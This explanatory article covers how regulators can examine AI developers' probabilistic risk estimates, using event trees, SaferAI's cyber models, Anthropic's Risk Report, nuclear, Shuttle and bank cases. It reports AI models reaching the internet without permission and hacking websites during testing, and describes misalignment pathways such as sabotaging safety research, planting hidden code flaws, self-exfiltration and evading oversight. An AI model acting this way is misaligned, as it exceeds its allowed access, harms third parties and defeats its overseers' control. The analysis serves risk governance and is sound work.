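# How regulators can scrutinize AI developers' probabilistic risk estimates of their own models

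## How a developer estimates the risk of its own model, and who must see the estimate

The companies that build the most capable AI models also assess how much harm those models might do. They focus on large harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network, help for someone trying to make a biological weapon, or a model that sabotages the systems it works on. A probabilistic risk estimate gives the chance of a certain amount of harm, such as a 10% chance of more than a billion dollars of damage in a year. Some developers publish their assessments, and the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on what developers must assess and whom they must tell. The developer usually makes the estimate itself. It knows the model better than outsiders do, but it also stands to lose time and sales if the estimate is high, so a regulator who receives the estimate needs some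 way to judge it.

Such estimates are new to AI. Developers' safety policies have mostly rested on capability thresholds, under which the developer adds certain safeguards if an AI model passes a certain test of dangerous skill. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that such a policy doesn't measure risk. A test score describes what the AI model can do, but not who would misuse it, how often or against whom, so nobody can work out how far a safeguard has reduced the danger. They propose using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method from older industries, particularly nuclear power. PRA estimates how often a rare accident will happen by combining the probabilities of the smaller events that lead to it. The first reactor safety study applied it to whole power plants in 1975. The method suits AI because there is no long record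 of AI catastrophes to count, so their probability has to be estimated from the events that would lead to them.

### Building an estimate

The estimate starts with a scenario, which is one causal path from the use or behavior of an AI model to a defined harm. In an invented example, criminals make 200 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. Each attempt has one hard step, perhaps finding an unknown flaw in the target's software, followed by several easier ones. Attackers get past the hard step 2% of the time without the AI model and 5% of the time with it. Those who get past it complete the remaining steps 10% of the time, and each completed attack costs $500 million. These figures are parameters, the numbers that an analyst feeds into the risk model. "Risk model" here means the structured calculation that turns scenarios and probabilities into an estimate of harm, not the AI model itself.

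An event tree is the simplest way to lay the calculation out. It begins with a triggering event, in this case an attempt, and branches wherever things can go one way or the other. Of 200 unaided attempts, 196 fail at the hard step on average and 4 get through, and a tenth of those 4 end in a completed attack. With the AI model 10 get through and 1 attack succeeds. (A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the disaster back to every combination of causes that could produce it.) Multiplying along the branches gives the expected harm:

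- Unaided: 200 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $500 million = $200 million a year
- With the AI model: 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $500 million = $500 million a year

The unaided case is the baseline against which the analyst compares the risk. The difference of 300 million dollars is the marginal risk, the part that the AI model adds. The marginal risk depends on the baseline. If criminals already had a rival company's model that got them past the hard step 4% of the time, expected harm would be 400 million dollars before the new model arrived, and the new model would add only 100 million.

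Expected harm is a long-run average, so the harm in any given year can differ from it. In this example, a year has either no successful attacks and no loss, or at least one successful attack and a loss of at least 500 million dollars. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 33% without the AI model and 63% with it. A developer could report the increase of 300 million dollars in expected annual harm or the rise from 33% to 63%. Both come from the same parameters, but they give rather different impressions of the risk.

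The easiest mistake to make with an event tree is to treat dependent steps as independent. The 10% for the remaining steps should be the success rate among attackers who have already passed the hard step. Suppose the analyst instead took it from a survey of all attackers, half of them skilled and half not. With the AI model, the skilled half pass the hard step 9% of the time and the remaining steps 18% of the time, while the unskilled half manage 1% and 2%. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but because the same people tend to succeed at both stages, the true rate of completed attacks is 0.82% per attempt instead of 0.5%. Expected harm is therefore 820 million dollars instead of the simple tree's 500 million.

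A Bayesian network handles this with a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Here an arrow would run from "skill of attacker" to each of the two stages. Analysts can also run the network backward, from outcomes to causes. If they learned that an attack had succeeded, they would be about 99% confident that the attacker was skilled. The scenarios, the variables and the arrows between them make up the model structure, which an analyst can write down before anyone enters any numbers.

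The probabilities often come from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from specialists, which analysts use when data are scarce. In the common Delphi method, each expert first gives an estimate alone, the group then discusses its disagreements, and each expert estimates again. Murray and colleagues ask for three values per parameter, the most likely one and the two ends of a confidence interval, because a single figure such as "5%" would not show how unsure the expert was.

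The final estimate has to reflect that uncertainty. Suppose the experts think that attackers with the AI model pass the hard step 2%, 5% or 8% of the time, and that an attack costs 100, 500 or 900 million dollars, with the values in each set equally likely. The nine combinations give expected harms from 40 million to 1.44 billion dollars a year. Their average is still 500 million, but five of the nine fall below it and the highest is almost three times as large. Nine cases can be calculated by hand, but a real risk model may have dozens of parameters, each able to take any value in a range. Analysts then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every parameter, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is and lets analysts make statements such as "a 10% chance of more than a billion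 dollars".

### SaferAI's cyber estimates

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has carried out this procedure for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models, each for one type of attack. The researchers chose the nine by sorting possible attacks by attacker, target and method, and revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. The attackers range from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies.

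Each of SaferAI's nine risk models multiplies the same four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. AI can change all four, whereas in the invented case above it changes only the probability, and the first two are combined into 200 attempts. To estimate the probability of success, the team broke each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and linked the stages in a Bayesian network. The baseline values assume that attackers make little or no use of AI. They come from threat intelligence and past cases, and one specialist reviewed them for each risk model.

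SaferAI linked its risk estimates to particular AI models through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It used two, Cybench and BountyBench, both of which measure hacking skill. Estimators judged what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI model with a given score. When a developer tests a new AI model, an analyst can use this mapping from scores to parameters without calling the experts together again, and then run a Monte Carlo simulation to turn the parameters into a distribution of yearly economic damage. The mapping is the weak spot, because it is a judgment about how skill at test tasks carries over to real crime. Also, once an AI model can do every task in the benchmark, a better one gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

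A risk estimate can depend on who makes it. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a two-round Delphi study, but it covered only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values. Where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, often implied much less added risk. Their totals were also lower, by a margin that grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and their estimates were more confident. A developer that copied this method to save money would therefore tend to get a lower and more confident estimate, even if no one intended that.

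In seven of the nine scenarios, AI models with late-2025 capabilities raised the estimated risk above the baseline, and a model that could do every benchmark task raised it significantly further. The team found no regular pattern in whether amateurs or professionals gained more, and none of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed most about quantities and about the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They claim that the numbers let a critic point to the specific parameter that looks wrong, which is hard to do with a verdict like "significant risk".

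### Anthropic's estimate in words

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out its risk in a similar way but leaves out the numbers. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The most formal part of the report concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment here roughly means processing in the AI model that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The definition excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic describes eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including an AI model undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help later AI models, or copying itself out of the company's control.

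The risk, by Anthropic's definition, is the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned processing after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it into three parts. Covered risk arises through the eight pathways from misalignment that nobody put there on purpose. Uncovered risk arises by some route outside the eight, and engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI model deliberately built in. Only the covered part gets a full breakdown, by the kind of misalignment that might cause it:

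- Total risk = covered + uncovered + engineered
- Covered risk = the sum, over three kinds of misalignment, of (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

One of the three kinds is known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think its AI models already have. The other two, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, are unknown and severe. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. Anthropic's main claims about the factors are as follows.

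| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Do safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No main claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | No separate main claim | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

For uncovered risk Anthropic argues only that its list of threats is sufficient, and it grades engineered risk as low.

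The formula is sound, but its terms can't be multiplied when they are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.5%, so their estimates of that term will differ by a factor of ten even though both agree with every sentence Anthropic wrote. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, grants that the breakdown is true as accounting but doubts that it is useful, since no one knows how to measure the terms.

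The grades are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" for pervasive misalignment with four separate arguments. Two of them, taken alone, make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but they add less if they share a hidden assumption, and these may well share one. The first of Anthropic's main claims is that its AI models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A list of verbal grades doesn't show such dependencies, whereas a Bayesian network would link that claim to most of the others and let an analyst see how much the overall estimate changes when the probability of that claim changes.

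Anthropic's overall grade for misalignment risk was "low", up from "very low" in February. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher grade because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That was a cautious choice, but a single grade doesn't show whether the expected harm had risen, the range around it had widened, or both. A simulated distribution would have shown each separately. The grades also have no strict definition, as thezvi points out, and thezvi leans toward "medium" on the same evidence.

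The breakdown also cannot help with a threat that is missing from the list. According to thezvi, eight dangers that a company has thought of and prepared for are a poor sample of the ones that might surprise it. Outsiders have begun to examine Anthropic's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report.

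Besides verbal grades and full simulation, developers can use broad bands of likelihood with stated odds. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) in which each band spans about an order of magnitude and is set against levels of severity. A developer reluctant to write "0.7%" could still name a band, and a reader could then multiply its odds by the severity of the harm.

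### What developers must produce, and for whom

None of the four main sets of rules and commitments requires a developer to state a numerical probability of harm. One of them, the European code, calls for an estimate of probability, which can be given in words.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, signatories must develop scenarios, model the risk with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and then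 estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express the result as a number, a range or a grade such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" and SaferAI's distributions would both be acceptable formats.

The signatory sends the estimate to the Commission's AI Office in a report when it puts the model on the market. The public gets at most a summary. The estimate has a limited role even within the code, because signatories must use capabilities to define the levels of risk they will accept, but adding risk estimates is optional. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

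California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train AI models above a set amount of computation to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. For models used inside the company, they must send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

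SB 53 does not require developers to estimate a probability. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident, and it gives no number for how likely the harm must be. In the invented case above, each successful attack costs 500 million dollars, so none would reach the threshold, however many the AI model made possible in a year.

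New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which was amended in 2026, largely follows California's scheme. It too lets developers assess risk without estimating a probability. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

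The fourth set is voluntary. The White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", which is the administration's term for AI in general, dates from September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These commitments concern how a company organizes and checks its safety work, and it can meet them without estimating any probabilities. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

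## How the choice of scenarios, parameters and baselines moves the number

Under all four sets of rules and commitments, the developer still decides which causal paths to analyze, what values to give the parameters and what to compare the result with. The invented cybercrime example shows how much those decisions can change an estimate.

In the first, cautious version of the estimate, the AI model raises attackers' chance of success at the hard step from 2% to 5%, which adds 300 million dollars a year in expected harm. This version also assumes a second scenario, in which other criminals go after a different kind of target and add the same amount of harm. Finally, it assumes that the developer's safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, stop half of the added harm, which reduces the total from 600 million dollars a year to 300 million.

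The developer could first change the baseline to existing AI models. If those already get criminals past the hard step 4.5% of the time, the new model adds 50 million dollars of harm per scenario instead of 300 million. The developer could then assume that the safeguards stop 90% of the added harm because they blocked 90% of harmful requests in a test, so a tenth of the harm gets through instead of half. Finally, it could leave out the second scenario, perhaps because there is little data on it.

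| Choice | Cautious version | Favorable version | Estimate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | $300 million |
| Baseline | No AI | Existing AI models | $50 million |
| Share of added harm that safeguards stop | 50% | 90% | $10 million |
| Scenarios | Both | One | $5 million |

These choices have reduced the estimate by a factor of 60 (6 × 5 × 2) without anyone making a false statement. The rival AI models exist, the safeguards did block 90% of requests in the test, and the developer can say openly that it analyzed one scenario. Because the reductions multiply, a few choices that each look reasonable can lower the estimate this much.

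This range of defensible choices that lead to different answers is called analytic flexibility. People can use it without bad faith, since someone who hopes to release a product may honestly find the lower of two plausible values more convincing. There is also evidence from banks that firms use this freedom when they profit from it.

### Scenarios: why an incomplete list gives a lower bound

Total expected harm is a sum over scenarios. An attack scenario can add to the sum or add nothing, so leaving one out can only make the total smaller. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where the discussion suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. Such estimates are still useful for finding the main dangers or comparing safeguards, but they are much less suitable for setting thresholds or assuring anyone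 that an AI model is safe.

An estimate that leaves out some scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk, so it can show that an AI model is over a regulator's limit but not that it is under. Suppose the limit is $100 million of expected harm a year. If the analyzed scenarios add up to $150 million, the model is over the limit whatever the developer has left out. If they add up to $5 million, the omitted scenarios could bring the total to $6 million or $6 billion.

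The bound is not fully reliable, because a developer may have overestimated the risk from the scenarios it did include, which would offset some of the omissions. An AI model that finds software flaws can also help defenders repair them, so its marginal risk in some scenarios may be negative. A developer could fairly object if a reviewer added all the missing attacks but none of the missing defenses.

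In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compared predictions with experience in several industries to see how much analysts usually miss. The 1975 reactor study had estimated the chance of a core melting at a US plant at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the prediction.

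Most of the excess came from scenarios missing from the study. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor missing from the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. Chernobyl began with operators taking harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not model at the time. Three accidents are weak evidence, and the American study did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet reactor type. Even without Chernobyl, though, the rate would be more than two and a half times the prediction.

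The gap between the actual risk and the risk from known causes seems to be largest when a technology is new. Early in the Soviet Molniya/Soyuz rocket program, the probability of losing a vehicle was about ten times what the known risks accounted for, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. Delta had almost no gap. Its engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

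AI developers are probably closer to the early Soyuz engineers than to Delta's, though the factor of ten from rockets can't be assumed to hold for AI. A rocket has one purpose and its engineers can list its components, whereas the same AI model may write software, advise a chemist and run a company's servers. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no objective test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have standard catalogues of attacks, and for loss of control there are no past cases from which to build a list.

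The developer also defines each scenario, and changing the definition can change the conclusion. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had rewritten it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. thezvi accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core list, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

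### Parameters: pilots, managers and a missing filter

People who agree on a scenario can still disagree widely about its probability. Anthropic gives no numbers for misalignment, but it does for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor tries to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade.

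None of these ranges looks extreme. Multiplying the low ends gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 per actor per decade, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. With ten such actors, the risk per decade ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 400. These are the lowest and highest per-decade figures in thezvi's account. thezvi thinks the values for attempts and for use are too low, and asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind. The number of actors matters as much as any of the percentages, since doubling it roughly doubles the risk.

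#### The Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

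The managers did not have two careful calculations to choose between. A NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the problem to the 1960s, when early risk estimates for the Apollo program were disturbingly high and NASA stopped making them to avoid public concern. NASA then avoided risk analysis for the Shuttle too. A PRA put the chance of failure at roughly 1 in 100, but only after Challenger.

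That was still too low for the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model of the Shuttle, which drew on 30 years of flights, to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the program. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce its figure for the first flight, which was 1 in 12. collectSPACE reported slightly different figures, produced by the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. By any of these figures, the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten, and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand.

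Missing scenarios explain much of the engineers' error. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what even a detailed PRA would have shown, mainly because nobody yet appreciated the dangers that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, 24 of which were safe, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

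The retrospective figures are also uncertain. If the chance of disaster per flight was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing those 24 flights safely. NASA may have been lucky, or hindsight may have made the recalculated risk too high, but neither possibility makes the estimate of 1 in 100,000 credible.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots recognizing and counteracting the problem within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that, years before the aircraft entered service, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),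 the regulator that certified the aircraft.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then made its own estimate that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had certified the same aircraft, but the crash gave it reason to doubt that crews would cope. It sent pilots an emergency instruction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people. Recalculating gave the FAA a much better estimate of the risk, but it still had to decide how long to tolerate that risk.

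AI developers make similar assumptions about how soon someone will notice a problem. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch misbehavior by its models. thezvi points out that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a review alerted the company.

#### Anthropic's biological-weapons filter

A parameter can also be wrong because nobody realized it was a parameter. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anyone estimating the remaining risk needs to know how often the classifiers catch a dangerous request and what share of conversations they check. An estimator can easily study the catch rate carefully and take the share checked for granted.

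Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the share had not been 100%. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's AI models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

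Afterward Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers). Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks similar gaps are more likely than it did before.

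In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk as of February "low". The gap already existed when Anthropic made the original rating, but finding it required comparing the traffic with the filter's coverage. An outside reviewer who checked only the company's reasoning would probably have missed it too.

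The better a safeguard performs in tests, the more a risk estimate depends on its being switched on everywhere. In the running example, suppose the safeguards stop 90% of the harm on the routes they cover, but a tenth of attackers use a route with no safeguards. The safeguards then stop 81% of the harm overall, and the harm that gets through almost doubles, from 10% to 19%. With safeguards that stop 99%, the same gap in coverage makes the remaining harm almost eleven times as large, from 1% to 10.9%.

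### Baselines: compared with what?

Developers can compare a new AI model with a world without AI, with the AI models already available, or with an industry in which every company behaves as they do. In its February report, Anthropic assesses two kinds of risk. "Marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the risk across the industry if all developers had similar AI models and practices.

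Here is how the three comparisons come out for a single scenario in the running example, with safeguards that stop 90% of the added harm:

- Compared with no AI, the new AI model adds 30 million dollars a year.
- Compared with existing AI models that already get attackers past the hard step 4.5% of the time, it adds 5 million.
- If five companies offered equally capable AI models with equally good safeguards, an attacker whom one company blocked could try the next. If the safeguards fail independently, about 41% of attackers would get help from at least one of the five. Together the companies would add about 123 million dollars.

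Companies' published risk thresholds already reflect choices about the baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon counted only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which makes today's tools the baseline. OpenAI instead described what a dangerous AI model could do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. That description stays the same when a rival releases something similar. Lawmakers choose baselines too. California's SB 53 excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). For such information, a developer can use a textbook as its baseline, but the law rules out using a competitor's AI model.

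#### The ratchet

If a regulator compares each release only with the last one, risk can climb without any release looking dangerous. Suppose the regulator permits any AI model that adds up to 100 million dollars a year to the harm expected from models already on the market. The first release raises attackers' success rate at the hard step from 2%, the rate without AI, to 2.5%. This adds 50 million dollars, so the release passes. A competitor's model raises the rate to 3%, adds another 50 million and also passes. After four more such releases, the rate is 5% and the total added harm is 300 million dollars a year, three times the limit, although each release added only half of what was allowed. If the regulator had compared every release with a fixed no-AI baseline, the third would have shown added harm of 150 million dollars and failed.

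A study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, gives a sense of how much harm a developer's choice of baseline could leave out of its risk estimate. The study concerns worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, that destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The researchers asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare, powerful exploits that such worms need. The median estimate of total expected damage was two to five times higher with this ability widely available, reaching tens of billions of dollars a year, so the AI capability would account for between half and four-fifths of the total. But once several AI models had the capability, each developer could truthfully report that withdrawing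 its own model would make almost no difference.

#### The dispute over marginal risk

There is still a good case for using marginal risk, because a decision should depend on what it changes. If criminals can get nearly the same help elsewhere, holding back one AI model prevents little crime and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. A company that had to answer for the whole industry's risk could be unable to release even a model safer than everything on the market, and attackers would keep using the less safe ones.

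The usual objection to marginal estimates is that other companies respond to what one company does. thezvi lists ways that Anthropic, by its own report's account, speeds up AI development elsewhere: other developers train on its AI models' outputs, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment. Part of a developer's baseline may therefore be a result of its own earlier releases. Withholding an AI model might also slow competitors down or make it easier for them to hold back, and a marginal estimate leaves out these effects if it is calculated with competitors' behavior held fixed.

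Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whose decision the estimate is for. A company choosing whether to release one AI model controls only that release, so marginal risk is relevant to its decision, provided the estimate accounts for how others will react. A regulator is usually choosing a rule for every company. That rule could also affect existing models, so the whole-industry comparison is the better guide. A regulator that accepts only marginal risk estimates in effect treats every past release as permanent. That may be right when anyone can download the earlier model and nobody can recall it, but a company can still add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it.

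Another practical weakness of marginal risk is that it is often a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. In the running example without safeguards, a success rate of 4.5% with existing AI models gives added harm of 50 million dollars per scenario. The added harm falls to 5 million dollars if the true rate is a tenth higher, at 4.95%, and rises to 95 million if it is a tenth lower, at 4.05%, yet few people who study cybercrime could tell these rates apart.

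The no-AI baseline is also getting harder to measure. As criminals build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, there will be fewer attacks that anyone can confidently call unaided. The workshop paper on open problems suggests that researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and compare their performance with and without an AI model. These experiments can measure how much AI helps with a task, but not how many criminals would attempt it.

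### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer can begin by asking the developer to rerun the calculation with the main choices reversed. The running example has two baselines, two values for the safeguards and two sets of scenarios. The eight possible combinations give results from 5 million to 300 million dollars, and producing them all takes little work once the risk model exists. The choices matter less if the AI model is acceptable under every combination. If it is acceptable only under the most favorable one, the reviewer can focus on the choices behind that result.

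Regulators can ask how the developer searched for scenarios and who outside the company contributed. They can also ask which scenarios it considered and dropped, and whether it would still have dropped them if they had been easier to model. The developer should also say whether the total is a lower bound or a best estimate. If it has changed the definition of a scenario since its last assessment, regulators can ask what the result would have been under the old definition.

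The reviewer needs to know the source of each important parameter value and the date of the evidence. Participants in the AI workshop wanted a running record of the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence and level of confidence, so that someone could see which assumptions a new event had overturned. The reviewer should ask whether the developer measured the value under realistic conditions or took it from a test that its own staff designed, and whether anyone inside the company holds a much higher estimate, as NASA's engineers did. For a safeguard, the reviewer should also ask which users, products and internal tools it does not cover, and how the developer checked.

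Regulators can ask which AI models the developer included in the baseline, and whether the developer or anyone else could still withdraw those models or make them safer. They can also ask for the total harm added since a fixed date, counting earlier releases, and how much harm the other developers would add together if they all made the same comparison and reached the same decision.

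## What happens when firms are rewarded for low estimates: the evidence from banks

A regulator can ask a developer all these questions and still not know how far to trust the answers. Banks offer the best evidence on how firms estimate risk when they benefit from low estimates. Since 2007, large banks have been able to use their own risk models to calculate how much money they must hold against bad loans, and lower risk estimates save them money. Loan defaults are common, unlike AI catastrophes, so researchers can check the banks' estimates against what happened.

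### How a lower estimate saves a bank money

Of every 100 euros that a bank lends, perhaps 92 come from depositors and other creditors and 8 from shareholders. The shareholders' part is the bank's capital, and it takes the first losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, because borrowed money costs them less than shareholders' money, partly thanks to deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

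The Basel rules, written by an international committee of banking supervisors, at first required banks to hold about 8 euros of capital for every 100 they lent to a company, no matter how risky the company was. Because risky borrowers pay more interest, this encouraged banks to seek them out. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, tried to fix this by letting banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula then turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Banks designed their own risk models, which supervisors had to approve.

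Suppose a bank has lent a million euros each, without collateral, to 1,000 companies, and each company has a 0.54% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank needs about 60.9 million euros of capital. If it reports 0.38% instead, it needs only 51.9 million. It can pay the other 9 million to its shareholders, or keep it as capital for a further 173 million of loans. A supervisor would struggle to notice, because the two estimates imply 5.4 and 3.8 defaults a year, and a difference that small could easily be due to luck. The capital figures come from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a study of how German banks responded to the new rules.

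### German loans under two sets of rules

The study used loans of at least 1.5 million euros from the German central bank's register of large loans. The data covered 1,603 banks, and the 45 that adopted internal risk models accounted for about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the 45 banks' risk models one portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, a bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others still under the flat rule, and it reported default estimates for both. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year, when one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and the other's did not. Both banks were estimating the same thing, since a company's chance of default doesn't depend on the terms of either loan.

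The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, and they were too low. From 2008 to 2012, between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans under the banks' risk models defaulted each year, while the banks' average estimate was 1.8%. For loans still under the flat rule, where the estimates did not affect capital, the same banks were roughly right or a little too cautious: their average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loans defaulted each year. The underestimates are more striking because supervisors approved the better risk models first, and those models were slightly better at distinguishing weak borrowers from strong ones.

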